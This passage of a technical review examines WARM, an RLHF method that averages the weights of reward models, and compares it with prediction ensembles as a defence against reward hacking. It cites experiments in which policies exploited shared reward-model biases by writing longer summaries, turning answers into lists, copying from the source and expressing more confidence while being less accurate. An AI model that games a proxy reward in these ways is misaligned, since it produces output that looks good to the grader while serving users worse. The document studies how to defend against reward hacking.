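Using PaLM-L both to label the training data and to judge the results is a reasonable way to test whether the policy exploits the reward model, though it may seem circular. The reward model is trained to reproduce PaLM-L's preferences, so a policy that exploits the reward model's errors should lose when PaLM-L judges the summaries.

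This test can't detect errors in PaLM-L's own preferences. If PaLM-L overvalues long summaries, for example, the reward models will learn to do the same, the policy will write longer summaries, and PaLM-L will favour them in the final comparison. Lee and colleagues found that their policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model but still beat it after an adjustment for length. Ramé and colleagues report no such adjustment. The control model is also from the PaLM family, so it offers only limited protection against this kind of error.

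The paper's headline result is that a policy trained with WARM (M = 6) for 3,500 steps won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. This is a much better test than a comparison with the SFT model, because both policies were trained with reinforcement learning.

Using different numbers of steps is defensible because the single-model policy collapses earlier, and a careful developer would stop each run near its peak. But Ramé and colleagues don't explain why they chose 3,000 steps for the single-model policy. If another checkpoint of that policy was better, the 79.4% figure overstates WARM's advantage.

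The appendix also compares WARM and the single model after equal numbers of steps, at each of the three values of β. WARM's win rate ranged from roughly 20% to 80%, so the single-model policy was ahead at some points. The 79.4% is close to the top of that range and shouldn't be read as WARM's typical advantage during training. It is best read as an estimate of how much better the best WARM policy was than a good single-model policy, as judged by PaLM-L, on one task and for one pair of runs.

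### The comparison with prediction ensembles

The paper's plots compare a prediction ensemble of two reward models with WARM using two, six and ten. Only the two-model version of WARM is directly comparable, because it combines the same two models as the ensemble. It outperformed the ensemble in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that averaging weights does more than save computation. But that evidence comes from a single pair of reward models for each type of label.

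WARM's larger lead at M = 6 could come from averaging weights or from using more models. In the earlier example where covariance is half the variance, averaging the predictions of two models leaves 75% of a single model's variance, and averaging six leaves 58%. An ensemble of six should therefore have been a stronger baseline than the ensemble of two.

Ramé and colleagues limited the ensemble to two members to save computation, but four more would have increased the number of parameters in memory by only about a fifth, which seems feasible for at least one run. Later researchers have compared the two methods using more similar numbers of models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* compared five-member prediction ensembles with a WARM average of six.

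The ensemble was also weaker than it could have been because both members came from the same pre-trained model. Only WARM needs this, because it averages the members' weights. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), prediction ensembles hold up better under optimization when their members have different pre-training, though even these do not eliminate reward hacking. The original experiments therefore don't show that WARM beats the best prediction ensemble a developer could build. In separate experiments, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found no significant difference between the two methods except at intermediate KL.

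### One task and small models

All the reinforcement learning results come from summarizing Reddit posts. The later conference version of Ramé and colleagues' paper adds a test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which consist of conversations with an AI assistant. The team trained two reward models on both kinds of data and found no barrier between them. They also averaged a model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness, and the averaged model captured both criteria.

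This suggests that reward models for dialogue can be averaged too. However, the team measured only their accuracy on fixed pairs and did not train a policy against them. Accuracy was a poor guide on the summarization task, where small gains in accuracy came with large effects on the policies.

It is also unclear how the benefit of averaging changes with model size. Larger reward models tend to be harder to overoptimize, so averaging might help them less. But larger policies may be better at finding the errors that remain, although Gao and colleagues saw little effect of policy size up to 6 billion parameters.

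## Why might averaging weights beat averaging predictions?

In the original experiments, the weight average of two reward models did better than a prediction ensemble of the same two. In the simplest theory of weight averaging, the weight average approximates the ensemble, so it should save computation but otherwise change little. Ramé and colleagues propose that averaging weights also weakens whatever only some of the models have learned. This fits their measurements, but they derive it from a very simplified network. The effect also gives more influence to errors that all the models share.

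### When the weights are close together

The simple theory rests on a Taylor expansion. Take two reward models, and write φ̄ for the mean of their parameters and d for the difference between them. One model sits at φ̄ + d/2 and the other at φ̄ − d/2. If the score r varies smoothly with the parameters, then for any response

r(φ̄ + d/2) ≈ r(φ̄) + ½ g·d + ⅛ dᵀHd

r(φ̄ − d/2) ≈ r(φ̄) − ½ g·d + ⅛ dᵀHd

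where g is the gradient of the score at the mean, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves. The gradient terms cancel in the average of the two scores, which leaves

prediction ensemble − weight average ≈ ⅛ dᵀHd

The gap depends on the square of the distance between the models, so halving the distance cuts the gap to a quarter. In the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues prove the general version for M models. The two predictions differ by a term of order Δ², as do the two losses, where Δ is the distance from the mean to the model furthest from it.

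If the models are close enough, the weight average has the same lower variance as the ensemble, and its only advantage is that it needs less computation. The remaining curvature term could make either method better.

The approximation works well in several settings. For reward models trained on clean labels, the accuracy curves of the weight average and the ensemble nearly coincide on out-of-distribution summaries. *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space* (2026) reports a similar match for networks that solve partial differential equations. On one benchmark, a plain weight average of two networks had an overall error of 0.165, while averaging their outputs gave 0.164 but took twice the computation.

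Averaging weights works less well for networks whose weights are far apart. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, trained image classifiers from different random starting weights, then reordered the hidden units of one to line up with the other's. The single networks scored about 95.0%, the best mixture of weights 95.2%, and the best mixture of outputs 95.8%.

The theory also doesn't explain a pattern among fine-tuned models, which are much closer together. In *Model soups*, a greedily chosen ensemble of image classifiers beat the greedy weight average on the standard ImageNet test, 81.9% to 81.0%. On images from other distributions, the weight average won, 50.8% to 49.4%. A small approximation error could explain a difference between the two methods, but not why the ensemble won on familiar data and the weight average on unfamiliar data.

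### An experiment with swapped labels

To study this pattern in reward models, Ramé and colleagues used models trained with 25% of the labels swapped. They took the models in pairs and compared each pair's weight average with its ensemble on four sets of comparisons.

The table describes one pair of models, trained with the same settings but with the data in different orders. The ranges are approximate because they come from plots, and they cover the single models as well as both kinds of average.

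| Comparisons | Range of accuracy | Weight average relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45% to 49% | clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4% to 90.2% | slightly lower |
| Validation pairs from the same distribution | 76.6% to 77.8% | equal or slightly higher |
| Out-of-distribution pairs | 70.8% to 71.6% | higher |

For pairs with swapped labels, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. Across all pairs of models, the weight average's accuracy ranged from about 6 points below the ensemble's, on swapped labels, to about 2 points above it.

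Averaging two sets of weights removed only a small part of the memorization of wrong labels. The models order about 77% of unseen pairs correctly, so a model that had memorized none of the wrong labels would agree with about 23% of them. All the models in the table, including the weight average, agreed with at least 45%. The claim in slides by Ramé and colleagues that "WA generalizes while ENS memorizes", where WA is the weight average and ENS the ensemble, is therefore too strong.

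The gain on new data was also small. With clean labels, single reward models scored about 76% on the out-of-distribution pairs, so the swapped labels lowered accuracy by around 5 points. For the pair of models in the table, averaging weights instead of predictions recovered less than one of those points.

The direction of the differences is more informative than their size. The weight average fits the training data less closely, whether the labels are right or wrong, and does relatively better as the data become less familiar. But many kinds of regularization would have this effect. A single model trained for fewer steps might also memorize less and generalize slightly better. The experiment didn't test such a model, so it doesn't show that weight averaging reduces memorization of wrong labels in a way that other regularization doesn't.

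Kiss and colleagues tested whether simply disturbing the weights could produce a similar gain. They moved one image classifier a tenth of the way towards another trained network, and its accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 points. Moving it just as far in a random direction had no effect. So in their setting the benefit depended on what the second network had learned, though their networks were further apart than fine-tuned reward models are.

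### Why the weight average squares the probability

Ramé and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer model adapted from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. The first layer selects features of the input, and the second combines them into a score. Four assumptions come from Lin and colleagues:

1. The features are orthogonal, meaning that each is a direction at right angles to all the others, so no feature affects the contribution of another.
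2. The input is a list of these features with a small amount of normally distributed noise.
3. The first layer either passes a feature on completely or blocks it.
4. Training data are unlimited, and the second layer is the best possible one for the features it receives. Lin and colleagues prove that it then gives each of those features a weight equal to the feature's own vector, and ignores the rest.

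Ramé and colleagues reduce the original three classes to two, add a probability p that a training run learns a feature, and then let the number of runs grow without limit.

Let a equal 1 if a run has learned the feature and 0 if it hasn't. The feature has to pass through both layers, and each layer contributes a factor of a, so the feature adds a × a × (its strength) to the score. The ensemble averages this product over the runs. Since a is always 0 or 1, a² equals a, and the average is p. The weight average first averages each layer separately, which gives p in the first layer and p in the second, and then multiplies them:

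prediction ensemble: average of (a × a) = p

weight average: (average of a) × (average of a) = p²

A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods. A feature that a fifth of the runs learn has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the weight average. Ramé and colleagues extend the argument to L layers, where a feature learned by a fraction p of the runs has a weight of p to the power L, because averaging scales the feature by p in every layer.

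This could explain how averaging weights reduces an error that all the models make. In the swapped-label experiment, every model trained on the same wrong labels, so two models could memorize the same mistake. Suppose each does so through a private feature, one that the other model hasn't learned. In both models, a shared quality feature adds 1 to the score difference in favour of the better summary, and the private feature subtracts 1.5. Both models therefore score the worse summary 0.5 higher.

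The ensemble also puts the worse summary first, because it averages two negative score differences. The weight average keeps the shared feature at full weight but cuts each private feature to a quarter. The score difference becomes 1 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.25, which puts the better summary first.

The same arithmetic can also make the weight average worse than the ensemble. Suppose the shared feature is a bias towards length that subtracts 1, and each model has found its own valid sign of quality that adds 1.5. Both models and the ensemble then order the pair correctly, by 0.5, while the weight average orders it wrongly, by 0.25. The squaring depends only on how often runs learn a feature, whether or not the feature is a good guide to quality.

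### A worked example

Suppose a reward model can learn three features of equal strength. Nine runs in ten learn to recognize some aspect of quality (p = 0.9), every run learns to favour length (p = 1.0), and one run in five learns a feature that only helps to fit noise (p = 0.2). The table shows each feature's share of the total weight. It also includes an average of six models, where a feature's expected weight is p² + p(1 − p)/6.

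| Feature | p | Prediction ensemble | Weight average of six models | Weight average of very many models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 42.9% | 43.6% | 43.8% |
| Length | 1.0 | 47.6% | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 9.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

Averaging weights removes most of the noise, and six models are enough to get most of this effect. However, nearly all of the reduction in noise's share goes to length. Quality's share rises by only about one percentage point because one run in ten fails to learn it, so squaring reduces its weight too.

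The mechanism therefore suppresses errors that are specific to a run and gives relatively more influence to errors that the runs share. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a preference for length if each reward model had one. In this example it goes further and strengthens the preference. If every run learned quality too, quality and length would gain equally, with 49% each. The outcome depends on whether runs learn the valid features as reliably as the biases, and this is a particular concern for an easy cue such as length. (A prediction ensemble also keeps a shared bias, but doesn't add to its share.)

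Squaring also makes the scores smaller. The weights in the example add up to 2.1 for the ensemble and 1.85 for the weight average of very many models, a drop of 12%. With an unchanged KL penalty, this is roughly like raising β by 14%. That is another reason to compare policies at equal KL, where WARM kept its lead. Scale can't explain the best-of-N results either, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores highest.

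### Do real reward models fit the assumptions?

Neither Ramé and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues identified the features inside a real reward model and counted how many runs had learned each one. The argument therefore depends on how well its assumptions describe real reward models, and some of those assumptions matter more than others.

The assumption that runs learn a feature completely or not at all matters less than it seems to. The formula for two models with different scoring layers, ¼ (ω₁ − ω₂)(f₁ − f₂), allows the feature f and its scoring weight ω to take any value. With many runs, the gap between the ensemble and the weight average is the covariance of ω and f across runs. If runs that represent a feature strongly also weight it heavily, the covariance is positive and the ensemble gives the feature more weight than the weight average does. The all-or-nothing case is one example,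 with a covariance of p − p².

Orthogonality is harder to defend because a longer summary usually contains more information, so length and quality overlap. Changing the influence of one then also changes the influence of the other, and the simple shares in the table would no longer apply.

The assumption of unlimited data fits the swapped-label experiment badly. Lin and colleagues assume unlimited data to exclude errors from fitting label noise, since they want to study features whose link to the label breaks on new data. With unlimited data, memorizing individual wrong labels would not help a model, but the experiment measured that memorization. Ramé and colleagues connect the theory to the experiment by treating memorization as the use of features with a low p, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the original theory.

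The models' shared starting point also limits the effect. The p² argument treats every feature as something that each run learns from nothing, while the copies in WARM begin with the same scoring layer and with features from the same pre-trained network. If fine-tuning changes the scoring layer from ω₀ to ω₀ + Δω and the features from f₀ to f₀ + Δf, the score is

ω₀f₀ + ω₀Δf + Δω f₀ + ΔωΔf

Lin and colleagues show that, for a two-layer network close to its pre-trained weights, averaging weights and averaging predictions give the same first three terms and differ only in the last. So a new feature's influence scales with p² only through the last term. Its influence through the two middle terms scales with p, as in the ensemble.

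The last term is the product of two changes, so it is small if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. It is also the only term in which averaging weights can differ from averaging predictions. WARM's linear probing and mild training settings shrink it by limiting how far the weights move, which may be why the measured differences in accuracy are so small.

Taken literally, the result for L layers would imply much larger differences. In a 24-layer network, a feature that nine in ten runs learn would keep only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of its weight. The weight average would then lose many useful features and should behave very differently from the ensemble. Their accuracies are close, so pᴸ can't accurately describe models fine-tuned from the same weights.

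### When the theory favours weights

The model does make a further prediction that fits the evidence. Lin and colleagues divide features into valid ones, which always indicate the right label, and spurious ones, which indicate it in training but may fail elsewhere. Suppose two models each learn n_v valid and n_s spurious features, and share a fraction ρ_v of the valid ones and ρ_s of the spurious ones. Let s be the probability that a spurious feature's link to the label breaks on new data. The weight average then beats the ensemble if

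ρ_v / ρ_s > 3 (1 − s) × n_s / n_v

With twice as many spurious features as valid ones, the right-hand side falls from 3 when s is 0.5 to 0.6 when s is 0.9. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet as the shift grows, which matches the pattern in the swapped-label experiment and in *Model soups*.

In simulations with s = 0.9, averaging weights and averaging predictions were equally accurate when the models shared no features. When each model had 5 valid and 20 spurious features, of which the models shared 4 valid and 1 spurious, averaging weights reached 99.9% accuracy and averaging predictions reached 98.9%.

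The prediction that averaging weights works better depends on models sharing more of their valid features than of their spurious ones. Lin and colleagues conjecture that there are few valid features and many spurious ones, so two models will often find the same valid features but different spurious ones.

Their test of the theory is indirect because they inferred which features the models shared instead of measuring them. They combined CLIP, an image model pre-trained on captioned pictures, with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. As the theory predicts, the weight average beat the ensemble on variants of ImageNet, where both models should have learned relevant features. It did no better on pictures of places, cars, textures and food, about which fine-tuning should have taught the copy little.

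The conjecture may not hold for preference data. If labelers often reward length, bullet points or politeness, every reward model can learn the same few cues. If the models share all their spurious features, ρ_v / ρ_s can't exceed 1. In the example with twice as many spurious features as valid ones, the weight average would then need s above 0.83 to beat the prediction average, even if the models also shared all their valid features. It could still do better when a policy has moved so far from the training data that most spurious cues fail, but not under a moderate shift.

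### Other explanations

*Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) offers the most direct support for the idea that averaging removes what models don't share. The study merged the weights of fine-tuned language models and examined three kinds of unwanted knowledge: shortcuts, social biases and memorized training data. Merging strengthened knowledge that the models shared, and the merged model usually lost the rest. However, as Ramé and colleagues point out, the models in that study were trained on different datasets. Reward models in WARM train on the same data, so they share more unwanted knowledge.

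A different account concerns the shape of the loss. In *Model soups*, the researchers derive an approximation for the difference between the two methods. For two models with mixing weight α, it is

loss of weight average − loss of ensemble ≈ ½ α(1 − α) × (V − C)

C is the curvature of the loss along the straight line between the models, and it favours the weight average when the loss curves upward along that line. V measures how much the models disagree, and it always favours the ensemble. For image classifiers, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences between weight averages and ensembles, and usually had the right sign, once models trained at the highest learning rate were excluded.

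For a reward model that compares two responses, V is proportional to P(1 − P) times the square of the models' disagreement about the score difference, where P is the predicted probability that the first response is better. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model rates both responses as equally likely to be better and about 0.01 when it is 99% certain. Reward models can become overconfident far from their training data, which would reduce V and help the weight average there. They may also disagree more there, which would increase V. The weight average could therefore have an advantage that grows with distribution shift, but the formula doesn't guarantee one.

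Flatness is another possible explanation. If the loss changes little around the averaged weights, a change in the data that shifts the loss surface slightly should hurt performance less. *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives this idea some theoretical support by deriving a bound that links a merged model's performance on new data to the flatness of the loss around its weights, though the bound is for merging models trained on different tasks.

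Lin and colleagues object that flatness doesn't explain many experimental results. Flatness also better explains why a weight average beats its individual members than why it beats their ensemble, because the ensemble has no single position in parameter space.

The error formula from the DiWA paper, with its terms for bias, variance, covariance and distance, has a similar limitation. It explains why averaging diverse models helps, but Lin and colleagues note that it can't distinguish averaging weights from averaging predictions. Both methods reduce variance, and the distance term only measures what the weight average loses by approximating the ensemble.

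Ramé and colleagues also suggest that weight averaging makes the reward smoother, so that small changes to a response cause smaller changes in its score. Sharp jumps in reward can destabilize reinforcement learning and create errors that a policy can easily exploit. The added smoothness would follow from the p² argument if the features that runs rarely share are also the most sensitive to small changes. It could explain why modest differences in accuracy came with large differences between policies, since accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure how the score changes between those pairs.

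The team didn't measure smoothness directly. A direct test could make small edits to summaries and compare how much the scores change, after rescaling the scores to the same spread. Without the rescaling, the weight average could look smoother only because its scores are smaller.

*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) describes existing theory as fragmented and names linear mode connectivity as the dominant explanation for merging models trained on the same dataset. Linear mode connectivity explains why the average of two reward models still works, but not why it might outperform an ensemble. The framework's own bound applies to models trained on different tasks, so it neither confirms nor corrects the p² argument.

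## Which errors survive averaging, and would a prediction ensemble catch them?

Averaging reward models cancels mistakes that differ from model to model but keeps the mistakes they share. If every reward model favours longer answers, for example, WARM probably will too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, and so will a prediction ensemble. But an ensemble has two advantages over WARM. Its members can come from different pre-trained models, which makes their mistakes less alike, and their separate scores show where they disagree. In experiments, both advantages reduced reward hacking, but neither eliminated it.

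### Independent and shared errors

Call the amount by which a reward model overrates a response its error. Suppose that M reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their mean score then has variance

σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ) / M )

This is the sum of the variance and covariance terms in the DiWA formula, rewritten with ρ. Averaging M correlated models reduces variance as much as averaging M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent ones, so six models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models.

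Real evaluators can be at least this correlated. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a panel of four models had an effective size of about 1.5. The true effective size may be higher, because the study measured errors against another learned model's scores, and noise in those scores looks like an error the whole panel shares.

The paper also derives how much the members disagree, measured by the average squared difference between each member's score and the mean:

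σ² × (1 − ρ) × (M − 1) / M

The two expressions add up to σ², so the error variance of a single model splits into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that stays in the mean. The table gives the split for six models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left in the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 6.0 |
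| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Disagreement is lowest when the models share most of their errors, which is also when averaging helps least. But low disagreement could equally mean that all the models are accurate, and telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as human ratings. If five reward models each add a point for bullet points, their scores will be the same whether or not bullet points make a response one point better.

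These formulas assume that the models score responses on a common scale. They describe prediction ensembles and apply only approximately to a weight average, when the models' weights are close together.

### Penalizing disagreement

When errors do differ between models, disagreement is a useful warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_M:

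- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average of the scores minus λ times their variance

Suppose five models score response A at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all score response B at 3.5. A has the higher mean, 4 to 3.5. But A gets only 3 under the worst-case rule, and 2 under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5, because the variance of its scores is 4. B therefore wins under both of these rules, which avoids the error if the 8 was a mistake. If all five models had wrongly given A an 8, A would have won under all three rules.

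Coste and colleagues tested the rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up, using openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled the training pairs. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, mostly of 44 million parameters, which differed only in the scoring layer's random initialization and the order of the data. They ran the main comparisons with both clean labels and 25% of the labels swapped.

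In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy (swapped) labels. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy performed considerably worse as a result.

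The team also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated, and the uncertainty penalty mostly prevented this.

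WARM can't use either conservative rule, because a merged network produces a single score that doesn't show whether the original models would have disagreed. A developer could keep the original models and run them on a sample of responses. With six models and 1% of responses, this would add about 6% to the number of reward-model forward passes. It would show whether disagreement was growing, but it couldn't correct the reward for the other 99% of responses.

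Another option is to put several scoring layers in one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters three scoring layers on top of a shared body. This model reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model, on average over three training seeds. But the three layers use the same features, so they are likely to share any error that comes from those features.

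### What shared pre-training costs

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, like the models that WARM averages, all started from the same pre-trained weights. To find out how much this weakens an ensemble, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pre-trained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pre-trained model into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five whose members either shared a pre-training run or each came from a different one.

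The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they often disagreed about which summary was best. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, ordered 71.4% of summary pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 40% of the time if their pre-training differed and 57% of the time if it was the same.

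The team also measured how much a reward model overrates the responses it selects. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pre-training gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pre-training gave them 2.35. If the last score is closest to the truth, rescoring with models that share the same pre-training reveals less than half of the overestimate. WARM averages models that share pre-training, so much of the overestimate would remain in the average.

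The next table compares the two kinds of ensemble on Reddit summaries, using the mean of the members' scores. The judge was a larger T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning results are for the weakest KL penalty the team tried, where hacking is most likely.

| Size of each reward model | Test | Single model | Five models, same pre-training | Five models, different pre-training |
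|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Best-of-64, win rate over SFT | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | Best-of-64, win rate over SFT | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | Best-of-64, win rate over SFT | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| 220 million | Reinforcement learning, judge's reward | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Reinforcement learning, judge's reward | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | Reinforcement learning, judge's reward | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

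In best-of-64, using reward models with different pre-training more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble at every reward model size. In reinforcement learning, it helped a great deal at the two smaller sizes and made no difference at the largest. With the smallest reward models, a stronger KL penalty gave a better policy, which shows that even the ensemble with different pre-training led to hacking.

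The table also helps compare averaging small reward models with training a larger one. A single 3-billion-parameter model beat five 770-million-parameter models with the same pre-training in both tests. With different pre-training, the five smaller models nearly matched it in best-of-64 and beat it in reinforcement learning. WARM has to use models with the same pre-training, so a larger reward model is a serious alternative. However, the larger model here would need about four times as much computation per response as a weight average of the smaller ones.

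WARM can't switch to the better kind of ensemble, in which models are pre-trained separately, because averaging their weights depends on shared pre-training. That shared pre-training also makes the models' errors more alike. Different learning rates and starting checkpoints add some diversity, but they affect only the later stages of training, and much of the useful diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments came from pre-training.

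A developer with several pre-trained models could combine the two methods by averaging the weights of the copies fine-tuned from each pre-trained model, then averaging the predictions of the resulting models. Three pre-trained models with six fine-tuned copies each would require running three networks instead of eighteen. This should reduce both kinds of error, but neither Ramé and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues tested it.

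### Errors that every member makes

Even the ensembles with different pre-training had blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from the preference data, and found five that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- On a dialogue task, about half of the policy's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
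- On Reddit posts, summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled.
- On news articles, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, which makes a factual error less likely but the summary less informative.

The length of the Reddit summaries shows how a small shared bias can grow. The summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Every reward model learned this preference, and the policy pushed length far beyond anything in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to classify, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. If all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, they will agree despite being wrong.

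The members of these ensembles still shared an architecture, a pre-training corpus and a set of preference labels. Reward models from different developers might share fewer errors, though *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites several studies that found correlated errors across model families. More varied pre-training also can't correct a bias in the labels.

Shared errors affect the judge too. Eisenstein and colleagues used a T5 judge trained on the same labels as the reward models. When they repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, they found more hacking. The PaLM judges in Ramé and colleagues' experiments have a weakness similar to the T5 judge's.

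### Does a plain average do just as well?

Ramé and colleagues concede that WARM loses information about disagreement, but say a simple average often performs about as well as rules that use it. The results they cite from Eisenstein and colleagues support this. In best-of-64 with the largest reward models and different pre-training, choosing responses by their mean score won 90.0% of comparisons, compared with 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation and 88.3% for the lowest score. With the smallest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation instead raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

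*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found the same on mathematics problems. It compared six ways of combining or selecting five models' scores to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems. Three rules more elaborate than the mean, including the lowest score and a penalty for disagreement, each picked one for 13. This is weak evidence that the rules are equally good, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time and most problems had no correct answer among the 32.

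Coste and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since taking the mean was the only ensemble method that led to overoptimization in their best-of-N test with noisy labels. The type of noise may explain the difference. They swapped labels at random and used small reward models, which probably gave each member of the ensemble large errors of its own. Disagreement between members reveals such errors, but it can't reveal mistakes that every member learns, which real preference labels are more likely to contain.

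The plain mean is also more practical, because it needs no correction when the reward models' scores have different baselines. The Bradley-Terry loss compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt doesn't change the loss. These constants shift the mean equally for every response to the prompt. But if the ensemble uses the lowest score and the constants differ between models, that score may come from the model with the lowest constant instead of the most conservative one. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the loss that pulls the scores in each pair towards an average of zero.

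The reply is therefore reasonable about disagreement, at least for real preference data. But it doesn't address differences in pre-training, which also improved the plain mean. Losing them is probably the greater drawback of merging the models into one network.

### What the theory guarantees

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that prediction ensembles can overcome reward hacking under certain conditions. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

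1. The reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated runs of the same training procedure.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. The policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

The proof first shows that two reward functions with similar scores lead to policies of similar true quality. The average of n independent reward models moves towards the expected reward model, which is the average over all possible training runs, and the typical distance between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The true reward of the resulting policy therefore approaches, at the same rate, that of a policy trained on the expected reward model. If the expected reward model equals the true reward, training on a large enough ensemble is as good as training on the true reward.

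If every run tends to overvalue length, so does the expected reward model, and a larger ensemble only gets closer to a policy with that bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the shared hacks Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

The rate is also little help in deciding how many models a developer needs. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many models, and the bound multiplies the gap by a constant that can be enormous when the KL penalty is weak. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is about 5 billion. Real policies don't meet the third assumption either, since three common training methods fell well short of the optimum in the paper's own experiments, although best-of-N came close.

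The theorem doesn't cover weight averaging. A weight average of many models doesn't necessarily approach the expected reward model, because it can shrink features that only some runs learn (the p² argument).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* takes a different approach and asks how much a search can exploit the error that remains. If v is the variance of the error in the mean score, the expected amount by which an ensemble overrates its best-of-N choice is at most

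√( 2 v log N )

This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, since it can't affect the choice. With N = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the limit is 3.7 points for a single model, 2.8 for six models with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.5 for six independent models. More search raises the limit slowly, and correlation between the models removes much of the protection.

The bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, which is doubtful for the strange responses a policy may discover. It also assumes that the errors remain centred on zero as the search continues. The paper warns that this can fail when the policy changes in response to the scores, as in reinforcement learning. The bound is therefore a better guide to best-of-N than to the reinforcement learning experiments in which reward hacking was worst.

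### Removing one shared bias

If averaging leaves a known bias in place, a developer could try to remove it, for example by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can push the policy towards a different bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong public reward model, with four runs at each of three length penalties (0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens).

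The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words.

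Shorter answers could also have caused the fall in accuracy, even without a second bias in the reward model, because they leave less room to work towards the right response. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the policy hadn't lost its knowledge in general.

Standard tests of a reward model can miss this problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the policy to another bias or lowers its true quality, even if the true reward of every response is known. Their proof constructs four cases with identical test data but different starting policies, and the same correction has a different outcome in each. The solution is to examine the trained policy's responses and measure other likely biases as well as the one removed. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported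 enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

The study examined corrections aimed at one named feature, so it doesn't apply directly to WARM. But weight averaging also suppresses some exploitable features and leaves others, which the policy may then rely on more. This couldn't show up in WARM's accuracy on fixed pairs of summaries. The control reward is a better test because it scores the policy's own responses, but Ramé and colleagues didn't report how length, copying or expressed confidence changed during training.

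### Graders without weights to average

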